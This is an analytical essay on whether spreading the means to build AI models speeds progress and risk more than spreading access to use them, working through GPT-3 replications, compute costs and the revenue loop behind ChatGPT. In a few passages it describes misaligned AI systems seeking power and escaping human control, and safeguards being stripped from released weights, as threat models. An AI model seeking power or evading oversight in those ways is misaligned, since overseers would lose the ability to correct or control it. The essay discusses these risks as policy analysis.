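# Spreading the means to build AI versus spreading access to use it: effects on AI progress and risk

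## The two claims and how to test them

Artificial intelligence can spread when more people become able to build advanced models, or when more people become able to use models that others have built. In December 2022 Ben Cottier compared the two in a post about language models similar to GPT-3, a text-generating model that OpenAI introduced in 2020. The post is part of *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), a sequence Cottier wrote at the research organization Rethink Priorities. Its main argument was that people who wanted to slow the spread of AI would have more leverage over development, because training such a model cost, by Cottier's estimate, several times as much as even a very large deployment of it. In a footnote Cottier gave two other reasons for focusing on development, and thought they might be stronger.

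One claim, the progress claim, is that spreading things that help people develop models speeds up AI progress more than spreading things that help people deploy them. Faster progress shortens timelines (the time left until AI reaches some stated level), and shorter timelines raise existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. For Cottier, that level was transformative AI, meaning systems that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

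The risk claim starts from Cottier's view that a lot of the existential risk comes from misaligned AI systems that seek power, not from people who misuse AI. Cottier wrote that limiting the spread of deployment "would have a smaller effect on this source of risk."

Cottier did not say what the effect is smaller than. The claim could mean that limits on deployment do less against misalignment than against misuse, or that they do less against misalignment than limits on development would. The advice to concentrate on development depends on the second reading. The first matters because a government that restricts who may use a model should know which danger it is reducing.

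The footnote became more important in February 2023, when Cottier gave up the cost comparison for the most commercially successful models after concluding that they use much more computing in deployment than in development. Cottier wrote that the advice still held because of the other reasons, and because a developer has to pay for training up front, while a deployment can grow gradually.

### Building a model and running one

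To build a modern AI model, developers train a neural network, a layered web of simple processing units, on text, images or other data. An algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between units to reduce the network's errors. Those strengths, stored as numbers, are the model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, divides the work into stages. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips and produces a model with broad knowledge. Post-training then refines that model for particular uses, with less computing and a great deal of human labor. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

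Running a model means feeding it an input and computing an output from the finished weights. A developer may run its models only for its own staff or offer them to outsiders. Most outsiders get hosted access, which means they send requests through an app or a programming interface (API) and the provider runs the model on its own machines, keeping the weights to itself. The provider can therefore monitor what customers do, refuse some requests and close accounts.

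Cottier listed four inputs to AI development: compute (chips and the calculations they perform), data, algorithmic insights (methods for getting more out of compute and data), and talent. In the Rethink Priorities summary of *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Cottier picked compute over data and algorithmic insights as the input most worth attention for anyone trying to limit progress selectively.

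The two dangers are misuse and misaligned power-seeking. Misuse is harm that a person causes on purpose with an AI system, for example by having it write malicious code. In misaligned power-seeking, the system itself gains resources or influence to pursue goals its developers did not intend. At the extreme, this leads to what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it.

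### What can spread

Cottier uses "diffusion" to mean the spread of AI technology from one actor to another. It can happen through open publication, replication (someone trains an equivalent model), leaks, or theft. Cottier counts an actor as having obtained a technology even if what they obtain only has roughly the same function as the original.

| What spreads | What the receiver can do with it | Can the supplier take it back? |
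|---|---|---|
| Methods | Train new models, given chips and data | No |
| Chips | Train new models and run existing ones | Only if the receiver rents them |
| Weights | Run, copy, study and retrain one existing model | No |
| Hosted use | Obtain outputs from one existing model, on the provider's terms | Yes |

Methods are part of development, and hosted use is part of deployment. Chips serve both, but very few actors can gather enough of them for a leading training run, so it makes sense to count them among the means of development.

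Model weights are hard to classify because they provide both deployment access and some means of development. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on a rented server with nobody watching, which is the fullest form of deployment access. They can also do limited development, such as retraining the model for new tasks, studying its inner workings or removing its safeguards. The download replaces pre-training, the stage that needs the most computing, but doesn't include the chips, data or team needed to pre-train a better successor.

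This sort of development seems less limited now than it was in 2022. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, and less from larger models alone. A person who holds the weights can do both. A download is therefore probably worth more to a would-be developer now than when Cottier wrote, and a case about open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) should not be classed as deployment without an argument.

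Even hosted access gives developers some help in building AI. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who refined highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from leading systems. Distillation cannot directly advance the frontier, because it requires a stronger model to copy from, but it helps other developers catch up, even with models whose weights are private.

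### Faster progress for whom

"AI progress" can mean that the best models in the world get better sooner, or that more actors reach a level the leaders passed some time ago. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, separate the two with a simple model. In compressed form, let *I* be the money a developer spends on training compute, *e* the efficiency with which current chips and algorithms turn that money into useful training, and *f* a rising function that gives the resulting performance:

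performance = *f*(*e* × *I*)

Suppose *e* doubles. A developer with the same budget gets a better model, which Pilz and colleagues call the performance effect. A developer who only wants the old performance gets it for half the money, so more people can afford it. This is the access effect, and it can be very large. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

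In the model, leaders and followers enjoy the same gains in efficiency, so leaders stay ahead while followers reach levels that only leaders had reached before. Pilz and colleagues point out that things have been less equal in practice, because the largest investors have increased their spending faster than others and may keep some of their methods to themselves. Publishing a method raises *e* for everyone who did not already have it, including leaders. Selling chips to a follower raises that follower's *I*. Releasing weights immediately brings followers up to the level of the released model, but does not directly help a leader who already has a better one.

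This distinction is decisive for the progress claim, because transformative AI arrives sooner only if the frontier moves faster or a follower overtakes it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in a November 2025 update, put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. A gap of that size could exist whether the frontier is moving quickly or slowly.

Catching up can still advance the frontier indirectly. Cottier argued that AI research is too broad for any leader to make every necessary discovery first, so the leader gains from insights that others share. Close competitors also give leaders a reason to hurry. However, Cottier conceded in another footnote that access to a finished model weakens the incentive to build one, at least for actors who only want to use existing models. But commercial deployment brings in revenue that pays for training. This link is the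 most obvious threat to the progress claim, because it makes the spread of use a cause of development.

### From spread to misalignment risk

The footnote gives only one way that spread could lead to danger, which is that powerful systems would arrive sooner and researchers would have had less time to learn how to make them safe. This is plausible, but it assumes that safety work does not speed up too. Cottier's reason for pessimism was that more actors work on improving and applying AI capabilities than on scrutiny or alignment, the effort to make systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

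The number of actors matters separately. Pilz and colleagues observe that even if frontier developers recognize a model as uncontrollable and decline to deploy it, the ability to create such a model keeps spreading, which greatly increases the chance that someone eventually deploys one. If each of *n* developers independently has a probability *p* of releasing an uncontrollable system, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 2%, three developers give a chance of about 6% and thirty give about 45%. Developers who share methods or start from the same weights are not independent, so the chance could rise more slowly as developers are added, but it would still rise.

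Misalignment risk depends on how AI is used as well as how it is built. If a model is already misaligned, every organization that gives it tools, money or passwords gives it another way to cause harm, so restricting deployment would directly reduce the risk. The risk claim looks weakest in this case. It looks strongest when the dangerous system operates inside the company that built it, because restrictions on outside customers do not affect internal use.

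The last route is through how much care developers take. Close competition makes them less willing to accept what Cottier and others call the alignment tax, the extra cost in money, time or performance of making a system safe. Spread can also undo a developer's care after a model is released. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the release of weights as irreversible and the safeguards on released models as relatively easy to remove, so people who download a model need not be as cautious as its original developer. But spread can also improve safety. Cottier counted among the benefits of diffusion that actors with fewer resources can scrutinize the leading developers, and that alignment research can go on outside them.

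These routes can have opposing effects in a single case. A developer that releases weights might not change when transformative AI arrives, but might multiply the number of people running a capable model and give outside safety researchers a real model to study. Whether misalignment risk rose would depend on the sizes of these effects, which nobody has measured well.

### The premise Cottier did not argue

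The advice to concentrate on development assumes that misaligned transformative AI poses more total existential risk than misuse does. Cottier acknowledged this assumption but did not defend it. A small calculation shows how much the advice depends on it. Suppose limits on development would remove 20% of the risk from misalignment and 10% of the risk from misuse, while equally burdensome limits on deployment would remove 5% and 30%, respectively. These percentages are arbitrary, though they are consistent with both readings of the risk claim.

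If misalignment carries a risk of 8% and misuse 2%, limits on development remove 1.8 percentage points of risk and limits on deployment remove 1.0. If the two risks are swapped, development limits remove 1.2 points and deployment limits remove 2.5. With these fractions, development limits remove more risk only when the misalignment risk is more than a third larger than the misuse risk. Someone could therefore accept everything in the footnote, agree that misalignment is somewhat the bigger danger, and still reduce risk more by restricting deployment.

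Reversing the premise does not always favor deployment limits, however, because it matters who the misusers are. Cottier thought existential misuse would most likely come from a single large actor such as a government. An actor of that size can train its own models, so restricting hosted access would hardly affect it. Restricting deployment helps most if the misusers are numerous and poorly equipped. Cottier could also imagine a future in which tens or even thousands of actors were capable of catastrophic misuse.

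More of the visible evidence up to late 2025 pointed to misuse than to misalignment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers evidence from before December 2025, found that criminal groups and state-associated attackers were using general-purpose AI in their operations. It also concluded that the systems of the time lacked the abilities that loss of control would require. These findings do not refute the premise, which concerns catastrophes that neither danger had yet caused. But evidence about ordinary misuse is much easier to find than evidence about misalignment, so a count of incidents would be biased toward misuse.

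### Four questions for every case

Eight episodes between 2020 and December 2026 supply the evidence, and each has to answer the same questions.

1. What spread? Methods, chips, weights and hosted use have different effects, and a single event often releases more than one of them.

2. To whom did it spread? A rival laboratory with its own data centers can turn a published method into a new frontier model. A hobbyist or a criminal group mostly gains the use of what already exists.

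3. Whose progress changed? The answer has to separate the frontier from the followers, and it has to allow for what would have happened anyway. Different teams often reach the same idea independently, so a model that appears after a publication need not owe its existence to it. The progress claim is also comparative. Showing that the spread of development sped things up is not enough if the spread of deployment sped them up by as much.

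4. Which risk moved? For misuse there are attacks and attempted attacks to examine, along with the question of whether the attackers had a substitute, another model that would have served them about as well. Existential risk from misalignment leaves no such trail, so the evidence has to come from the routes that lead to it: the date at which powerful systems arrive, the number of actors who build or run them, and the care those actors take.

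## GPT-3 and its copies, 2020 to 2022

OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, published on May 28, 2020, gave the model's design, size (175 billion parameters, or individual weights) and training settings. OpenAI kept the weights and its training software private. That summer, people outside the company began using the model through an API. OpenAI reviewed their applications and capped how much text they could generate.

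Other developers therefore had a fairly complete description of how to build GPT-3, and some outsiders had limited use of it, but nobody outside OpenAI had the model itself. By September 2022 about a dozen models of the same kind existed. Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* is mostly an attempt to explain how they came about, and the two claims in the footnote grew out of that work.

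### How Cottier chose and compared the models

Cottier called a model "GPT-3-like" if it was trained to predict text piece by piece, used its whole network for every prediction, and took at least 10^23 arithmetic operations to train, about a third of GPT-3's total. Cottier found thirteen such models by filtering a public database of machine learning systems, then adding models that experts mentioned and models from a list of Chinese systems.

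Cottier studied nine models in detail, including GPT-3. Seven met the definition. The other two, PanGu-alpha from China and GPT-NeoX-20B from the independent research collective EleutherAI, were attempts that fell short. For each model, Cottier recorded its date, training computation, cost, core team size, performance relative to GPT-3, and what its developers had published. The work took about 500 hours and drew on conversations or emails with some 30 experts, about 17 of whom had worked on large language models.

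Much of the data is rough. Cottier warned on the cover sheet of the case database that the data was incomplete and did not always come from the most reliable sources available. Rethink Priorities' *Conclusion and Bibliography for “Understanding the diffusion of large language models”* says that the estimates often span a factor of ten and that many of the main conclusions rest on argument and intuition.

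A bigger problem for the progress claim is that nearly all the cases in the sample are models that somebody finished and announced. An organization that considered training a model and decided against it would be missing, as would a secret government project. The study is good evidence about who built such models, when, and with what resources, but much weaker evidence about what those developers would have done if GPT-3 had never appeared.

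It also covers only one kind of AI. Imitations of DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, appeared much faster than imitations of GPT-3. In a comment, Cottier estimated that one DALL-E 2 imitation, Stable Diffusion, was about 36 times cheaper to train than GPT-3, because it needed a sixth of the computation and its developers had chips about six times as efficient. But the game-playing system AlphaGo Zero took about two years to copy, much like GPT-3.

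### How long the copies took

| Date | Event | Time after GPT-3's paper |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | DeepMind finishes Gopher, which outperforms GPT-3 | 7 months |
| May 2021 | Naver, a South Korean company, announces HyperCLOVA | 12 months |
| May 2022 | Meta offers the weights of OPT-175B to approved researchers | 23 months |
| July 2022 | The BigScience collaboration lets anyone download BLOOM | 25 months |

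DeepMind took only seven months to produce a better model than GPT-3, called Gopher, but did not publish the paper on it until December 2021. This delay made DeepMind look a year further behind than it was. Google's AI labs, which were then separate from DeepMind, took about 18 months to pass GPT-3 with PaLM.

By Cottier's standard, OPT-175B was the first successful attempt to replicate GPT-3 on purpose. It scored an average of two percentage points lower than GPT-3 across 14 benchmarks, which just met the threshold for "equally good". In January 2023 Cottier added a note accepting that both OPT-175B and BLOOM were very likely significantly worse than GPT-3 overall. The 23 months is therefore how long it took to release a weaker copy, and a public model as good as GPT-3 took longer.

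A narrow group of organizations built models like GPT-3. Cottier was 85% confident that every publicly known GPT-3-like model of those two years came from a company that worked on machine learning and had more than $10 million in capital, or from such a company working with academics or a state body. Not all of the developers were Western. A report on Chinese language models from the Centre for the Governance of AI describes a surge of large models over the same period, as leading Chinese laboratories began to compete more directly with Western ones.

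### What slowed copying

Cottier ranked access to compute as the biggest obstacle to replicating GPT-3 and engineering expertise as the second. In the average project, compute made up an estimated 87% of the combined cost of compute and salaries. Collecting the raw training text for GPT-3 would have cost about $660,000, a small fraction of the compute cost. EleutherAI never replicated GPT-3 because it could not get enough chips. Sid Black, the main contributor to its largest model, estimated a 40 to 50% chance that the team already had the necessary skills. Cottier thought this was overconfident, since the team never got to try.

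Salaries are a poor measure of expertise, though, because they leave out how hard it is to hire people who have trained a model of this size before. Cottier dealt with this by modeling how skill and money substitute for each other. Slightly rearranged, the model is:

budget = *P* × *K* × *D* / *U*

*P* is what the final training run would cost at list rental prices if the chips always ran at their theoretical top speed. *K* is total computation, including experiments and failed runs, divided by the computation used in the final run. *D* is the fraction of the list price that the developer pays, and *U* is the fraction of top speed that the chips reach.

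*P* is about $0.8 million for GPT-3's computation on the Nvidia A100 chips available in 2022. A team with only $1 million would have to run its chips at half of top speed (*U* = 0.5), own them at roughly 30% of the rental price (*D* = 0.3) and use no more computation on experiments than on the final run (*K* = 2). Cottier thought only the top laboratories could do that. A team with $10 million could run its chips at 30% of top speed, rent them at an ordinary discount for renting by the year, and use four times as much computation on experiments as on the final run. About four people with two years of relevant experience between them could do this. Money and skill could therefore partly substitute for each other, and which was the bigger obstacle depended on which one a team already had.

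The cost of compute for such a model was also falling. Cottier estimates that the whole GPT-3 project used $49 million of compute and the OPT-175B project $6 million. The difference came mostly from newer chips, which did more for the same price. Keeping others from building a model of a given ability therefore gets harder every year, even if they still can't build the newest ones.

### What sped it up

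Cottier judged that publicity about what GPT-3 could do was the most important factor in speeding up efforts to copy it, followed by sponsored compute and then free software for training large models.

The publicity came from early API users rather than from the paper, which OpenAI had made deliberately dull and released without its usual blog post. For about six weeks, Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1 or 2% of their later peak. They took off after July 11, 2020, when the users began posting demonstrations on Twitter, and peaked in the week of July 19. The posts that attracted the most attention showed GPT-3 writing working computer code. Letting people use the model therefore helped publicize the method of building it. This is direct evidence against the progress claim, because Cottier ranked that publicity as the leading accelerator of development. It is not conclusive, since OpenAI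 could have produced much the same excitement with its own demonstrations.

The leading developers seem to have mainly needed the idea behind GPT-3. Cottier concluded that Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and chips for a similar model, but had not realized how useful such models were or how predictably they improved with size. His best guess was that knowing about GPT-3 sped up their work by six months, with a 90% interval of one to 18 months.

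The evidence for that figure is thin. Geoffrey Irving, a senior author of the Gopher paper, told Cottier that GPT-3 had added "an organizational push" at DeepMind, but work on Gopher's predecessors seems to have begun before GPT-3 became public. A researcher at an AI safety laboratory guessed that other developers had moved about a year earlier than they would have otherwise. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, found GPT-3 impressive but not surprising. Cottier started from an estimate that GPT-3 had arrived 11 months ahead of expectations, based mostly on trends in training computation. Those trends reached GPT-3's level anywhere from nine months to more than six years after OpenAI did, depending on which models Cottier included. Cottier also could not tell whether inside knowledge, the paper or the later excitement had sped up other developers.

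If the six-month figure is roughly right, it supports the progress claim in one respect, because the insight that increasing scale improves performance is a method, and it reached organizations that could use it at the frontier. Its spread also brought powerful systems nearer, which is the danger Cottier had in mind.

The other two accelerators mostly helped followers. CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, gave EleutherAI free use of its chips, partly to test them. French research agencies gave BigScience €3 million worth of time on a public supercomputer. These gifts brought their recipients close to where the leaders had been in 2020. OPT-175B, BLOOM and at least two other models used Megatron-LM, a free program from Nvidia for spreading training across many chips. Cottier guessed that a lack of ready-made training code had delayed EleutherAI by two months and Meta by two weeks, and that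 the published settings for GPT-3 saved a replicator about 8% of the compute bill. Each release made the next copy a little easier to build, a process Cottier called a diffusion cascade. But Cottier did not think such releases had much effect on Google, DeepMind or OpenAI.

### What it cost to build and to run

Cottier then compared the cost of developing a GPT-3-like model with the cost of putting one to work.

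| Activity | Compute cost, best guess | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Develop a GPT-3 replica from scratch | $13 million | $4–36 million |
| Largest viable deployment | $2.6 million | $1–6 million |
| Help a million programmers for a year | $2 million | $0.3–8.4 million |
| Write text equal to 1% of Twitter for a year | $160,000 | $88,000–260,000 |
| Run one copy of BLOOM for a day | $240 | Not given |

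The "largest viable" deployment here is the one with the most output that some actor could already have carried out and would have found worth the money. Cottier combined the Twitter and programming scenarios and adjusted the result upward to get $2.6 million, about a fifth of the cost of development. The interval for that share ran from 10 to 68%, so Cottier did not rule out that the two costs were close. The share also depends on the developer used for comparison, and the same deployment would be more than 40% of the $6 million development cost of Meta's project.

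The Twitter scenario represented an automated disinformation campaign. Running it through OpenAI's API would have cost about $1.9 million, if OpenAI had allowed it. Using BLOOM would have cost less than a tenth as much, with no provider monitoring the campaign. Releasing BLOOM's weights therefore increased the potential for misuse and gave propagandists a possible substitute if OpenAI closed their accounts. But Cottier did not test whether BLOOM wrote well enough for the job and gave no example of anyone trying it.

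Cottier estimated that about 5,000 people could run BLOOM on a server they rented or owned, with a 90% interval of 100 to 45,000. Cottier started with the roughly two million computer science graduates in the US workforce, scaled that number up to the world by population, kept the top 1%, and assumed that 1% of those had the necessary knowledge of machine learning. One reader replied that running a similar model of 120 billion parameters had taken about five hours and $10, and Cottier later allowed that the task might be easier than the estimate assumed. The number of people with the skill matters less once one of them shares the result. Cottier expected that whenever weights became public, somebody would build a convenient service on top of them, as Hugging Face did for BLOOM.

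This was the basis for Cottier's advice to concentrate on development. Only a few well-funded organizations could build such a model, but thousands of people could run one. Developers were also best placed to deploy their models, because they had most of the relevant skills, held the only copy at first, and had more than enough chips from training to serve users. The argument holds only while weights stay private. Once BLOOM's weights became public in July 2022, people could use its abilities without first covering the $13 million development cost.

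### Does the conclusion survive the correction?

In February 2023, Cottier issued a correction concluding that the most commercially successful models cost more to deploy than to develop. The original post had cited two sources that attributed 80 to 90% of the cost of machine learning to running models, which would make deployment four to nine times as expensive as training. Because neither source explained its figure and both had reasons to exaggerate, Cottier raised the estimate for deployment only from 12% of the development cost to 20%. The correction relied on sources that Cottier found more credible. Facebook had reported devoting 70% of its power capacity for AI to running models, 20% to training and 10% to experiments. Google had reported that running models took about 60% of the energy it used for machine learning. These figures cover each company's machine learning as a whole, so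 they are weak evidence about language models in particular. The third source, the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that serving ChatGPT cost more every week than training it had.

Cottier's fallback argument was that developers have to pay for training up front. This is convincing for small actors, and stronger than the original argument. Someone who wants a little output from BLOOM can pay $240 to run it for a day, but nobody can spend $240 training a small part of a model and get a useful fraction of its abilities. People are kept out by the minimum they must spend to get started, so that is the right amount to compare, not the total that the most successful company eventually spends on its users.

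The advice is weaker for very large deployments. Serving a successful product now takes more chips than training it did, so a developer can no longer simply reuse its training hardware, as Cottier assumed it could. If a danger arises only when an AI system runs at very large scale, limiting chips would restrict that deployment as well as training. Cottier left open what resources a deployment with transformative effects would need.

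The correction also strengthens the case that use helps fund development. Cottier had already noted that a small, profitable deployment can pay for a larger one and attract investors. If most of the compute goes to deployment, most of the revenue probably comes from it too. The investment that followed ChatGPT soon made this link between use and development much more important.

### The price of use and the cost of training

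Cottier estimates that 150 million English words cost about $4,000 through OpenAI's API in 2022, but only $240 from BLOOM on a rented server. The price of using a model can therefore fall sharply without making it more affordable to train one.

Better training methods can lower both the cost of training a model and the cost of running it, though by different amounts. Training a model like GPT-3 takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. OpenAI used 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3.1 × 10^23 operations. In March 2022 DeepMind published new scaling laws, formulas that predict performance from *N* and *D*. Cottier calculated that, under these laws, a model with 15 billion parameters trained on 1.17 trillion tokens would match GPT-3 with about 1.05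 × 10^23 operations, which cuts the training cost by two-thirds. The smaller model also needs only about a twelfth of the computation for each token it generates, because that computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. Publishing a better training method can therefore spread the use of models more than their development.

Cheaper use strengthens Cottier's point that small deployments are hard to prevent through cost. But it doesn't make the original comparison of totals valid, because if prices fall tenfold and people use ten times as much, total spending on deployment stays the same.

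### Refusing access and offering it

GPT-3 gives two reasons to doubt that development and deployment can be limited separately, as the advice to restrict one kind of spread assumes.

Refusing access to a model can lead others to build their own. OpenAI's API did not let researchers inspect GPT-3's internals or alter it freely, and Cottier found enough demand for such access that several organizations spent millions of dollars on models with more open weights. Meta presented OPT-175B as a way to make research on large models reproducible and bring more people into it. More than 1,000 researchers joined the collaboration that produced BLOOM. If OpenAI had given its weights to qualified researchers, some of this effort might have gone into studying GPT-3 instead of rebuilding it. The refusal increased the number of teams that knew how to train such a model, and therefore the number of actors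 who might someday build something dangerous. It did not obviously advance the frontier, because the copies were weaker than GPT-3, which was already two years old.

Only some of the copies were made because OpenAI refused to release GPT-3. DeepMind and Google had their own reasons to build large models and would probably have done so even if OpenAI had released it. Cottier thought the most obvious motive for a company was to develop products with its own model.

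The second reason, the reverse of the first, is that offering access can prevent development, as Cottier conceded. A business that wants a program to summarize documents has little reason to train a model if it can rent one. But Cottier expected companies competing for sales and governments concerned about national security to want their own models anyway.

Neither effect refutes the progress claim as literally stated. If wider use discourages new developers, spreading deployment access speeds progress even less than Cottier supposed, or perhaps slows it, and the ranking holds. But acting on the claim by restricting use might spread development, because closing an API or withholding weights could push the excluded users to build. The publicity that GPT-3's early users generated challenges the ranking more directly, because in that case wider use encouraged developers.

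We cannot tell from Cottier's cases which effect is larger. OpenAI's API was available while most of the GPT-3-like models were under development, so it did not deter everyone from building their own. But any organization it deterred would be missing from Cottier's list.

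## ChatGPT and the money that paid for development

OpenAI released ChatGPT on the web on November 30, 2022, a few weeks before Cottier published the two claims. Anyone could open an account and use it for free. The underlying language model was a descendant of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the preferred kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI kept the weights and did not publish a full description of how it had built the model, so almost all that spread was the ability to use the model on OpenAI's servers. People learned very little about building such a model, so if ChatGPT sped up development, it did so because people used it. This makes ChatGPT the strongest case against the progress claim.

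When people use AI products, they can speed up AI development by helping to pay for it. Customers bring in revenue, and investors put in money because they expect more revenue to follow. Companies spend this money on chips and staff, which allow larger training runs and better models that attract more customers.

### Users and revenue

Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the research group Epoch AI put the number of people using OpenAI's products at around a billion. Most of them pay nothing. In 2026 The Next Web reported 50 million paying subscribers and nine million paying business users.

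GPT-3 had earned very little. OpenAI reportedly took in $28 million in all of 2022, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). By December 2023 its annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had passed $1.6 billion, which *OpenAI annualized revenue tops $1.6 billion* (Joseph, 2023) attributed to strong growth from ChatGPT. Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, then grew even faster by selling to businesses and programmers. You and Bye estimate that the two companies' combined annualized revenue rose from $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 to $105 billion in August 2026.

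Growth has since slowed. OpenAI first indicated annualized revenue of $70 billion for September 2026, then told investors that the true figure was $20 billion lower (The Irish Times, *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication*, 2026). It was still about $50 billion at the end of November, and the quarter was running nearly 20% below the company's projections (EconoTimes, *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*, 2026). Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter, but its growth slowed too (Nolan, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). The two companies' figures are not quite comparable because, when a customer buys through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and OpenAI counts only its own share.

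Not all of the $105 billion in revenue came from giving more people access. You and Bye attribute the surge of 2026 largely to coding agents, programs that write and test software with little supervision, which became good enough to sell widely in late 2025. Better models attracted customers, whose payments then funded further improvements.

### Investors and expected revenue

For several years, revenue covered only part of what the developers spent. Epoch AI cites an optimistic Anthropic projection for 2025 of $4.5 billion in revenue and a loss of $5.2 billion before interest, tax and depreciation. On those figures, investors would have covered more of Anthropic's spending than customers.

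By the time Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, its investors' money had become mostly a reserve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, and that it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. A reserve that large allows a company to sign contracts far larger than its sales would support. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at $895.4 billion, about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

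The large technology companies have made the same bet with their own money. Tom's Hardware put the combined capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at about $410 billion in 2025. For 2026, according to an October report in Fortune, Amazon planned about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Together that is up to $740 billion, about 80% more than in 2025. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected over $1 trillion for the large technology companies in 2027.

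The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the building boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they were spending more on buildings and equipment than their operations brought in. Such companies have to draw on savings or raise outside money, which they do because they expect to earn more later. Current revenue therefore understates how much development depends on use. For the same reason, a modest restriction on today's customers might do little to slow development, but a law that convinced investors there would never be a mass market could slow it a great deal, even before anyone lost access.

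### Chips, staff and training runs

The money reached the chip makers quickly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Nvidia's AI-related sales rose more than fourfold in 2023, and credits ChatGPT with starting the boom. OpenAI's growth is the best documented because the company disclosed the power capacity of the data centers it rents.

| OpenAI | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
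|---|---|---|---|
| Data-center power at year's end | 0.2 GW | 0.6 GW | 1.9 GW |
| Equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips | 103,000 | 386,000 | 1.7 million |
| Compute spending on research and training | Not given | $5 billion | About $8 billion |
| Compute spending on serving users | Not given | $2 billion | About $8 billion |

The last two figures for 2025 assume that research and training accounted for half of the $16 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing. Epoch AI judged their share to be roughly half in 2025, whereas it had been more than half in 2024.

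Serving users competes with development for chips. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of OpenAI's compute budget that went to research and training fell from about 70% to about 50%. But the budget grew so much that spending on research and training still rose by more than half. Without paying users, OpenAI could have used all its chips for research, but it could have afforded far fewer. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly its annualized revenue in November. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's compute spending is growing faster than OpenAI's, at about fourfold a year compared with threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

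Part of the money goes to staff. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* estimates that the number of employees grows each year by a factor of 2 at OpenAI, 2.4 at Anthropic and 1.4 at Google DeepMind.

More money does not necessarily lead to larger final training runs, which take only a small part of the compute that developers spend on research. Epoch AI explains that a company at the frontier must run many experiments to find out which of many plausible directions work. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. A larger final run would have taken more time, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably decided against it because of market pressure. Including experiments, developing GPT-5 probably still took more compute than developing GPT-4.5. Money from users therefore pays for a faster search for better methods as well as bigger models, and competition for those users can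 make a company release a model before training it as much as it could.

The boom also paid for a lot of computing that has little to do with frontier development. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta) together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Other chips ran open-weight models, recommended videos and advertisements, or did scientific work. The $740 billion is therefore a poor measure of how much ChatGPT helped frontier development.

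### User data and rivals

Users also supply data. OpenAI can train on consumers' conversations unless they opt out, and their questions show what people want from a model and where it fails. This data probably helped OpenAI improve ChatGPT as a product. It is unknown how much the data improved the model's underlying abilities, because no developer has published a comparison of models trained with and without it.

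Rivals' response to ChatGPT is easier to see. In February 2023 Google and Microsoft announced chatbots within a day of each other, and in April Google merged its main AI laboratory with DeepMind. GPT-3's early users had drawn other developers' attention to the method, but ChatGPT also showed those developers' managers how many people wanted the product.

Competition for customers also gave developers a reason to keep their methods secret. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI left out the kinds of detail it had published about GPT-3 and gave competition as one of the reasons. Wide use thus paid for development at the companies already ahead but slowed its spread to others. Cottier's comparison instead treats the spread of access and the spread of development as separate quantities, each with its own effect on progress.

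### The loop as an economic model

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's simulation of the world economy, models this loop in three parts. In the first, spending on chips and research adds to the stock of effective compute, which is physical computation scaled up to reflect better algorithms. The second part converts effective compute into automation. More compute for training raises the share of work tasks that AI can do, and more compute for running models raises the number of "digital workers" available to do them. The third part calculates economic output from human labor, digital workers and capital. Some of that output goes back into chips and research.

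In GATE, a trained model adds to output only when it is run, so the loop requires deployment. The loop's speed depends on how much extra output each round of automation yields and how much of that output is reinvested in AI. Tasks that AI cannot yet do limit total output, and building data centers quickly costs more, so growth does not rise in proportion to investment.

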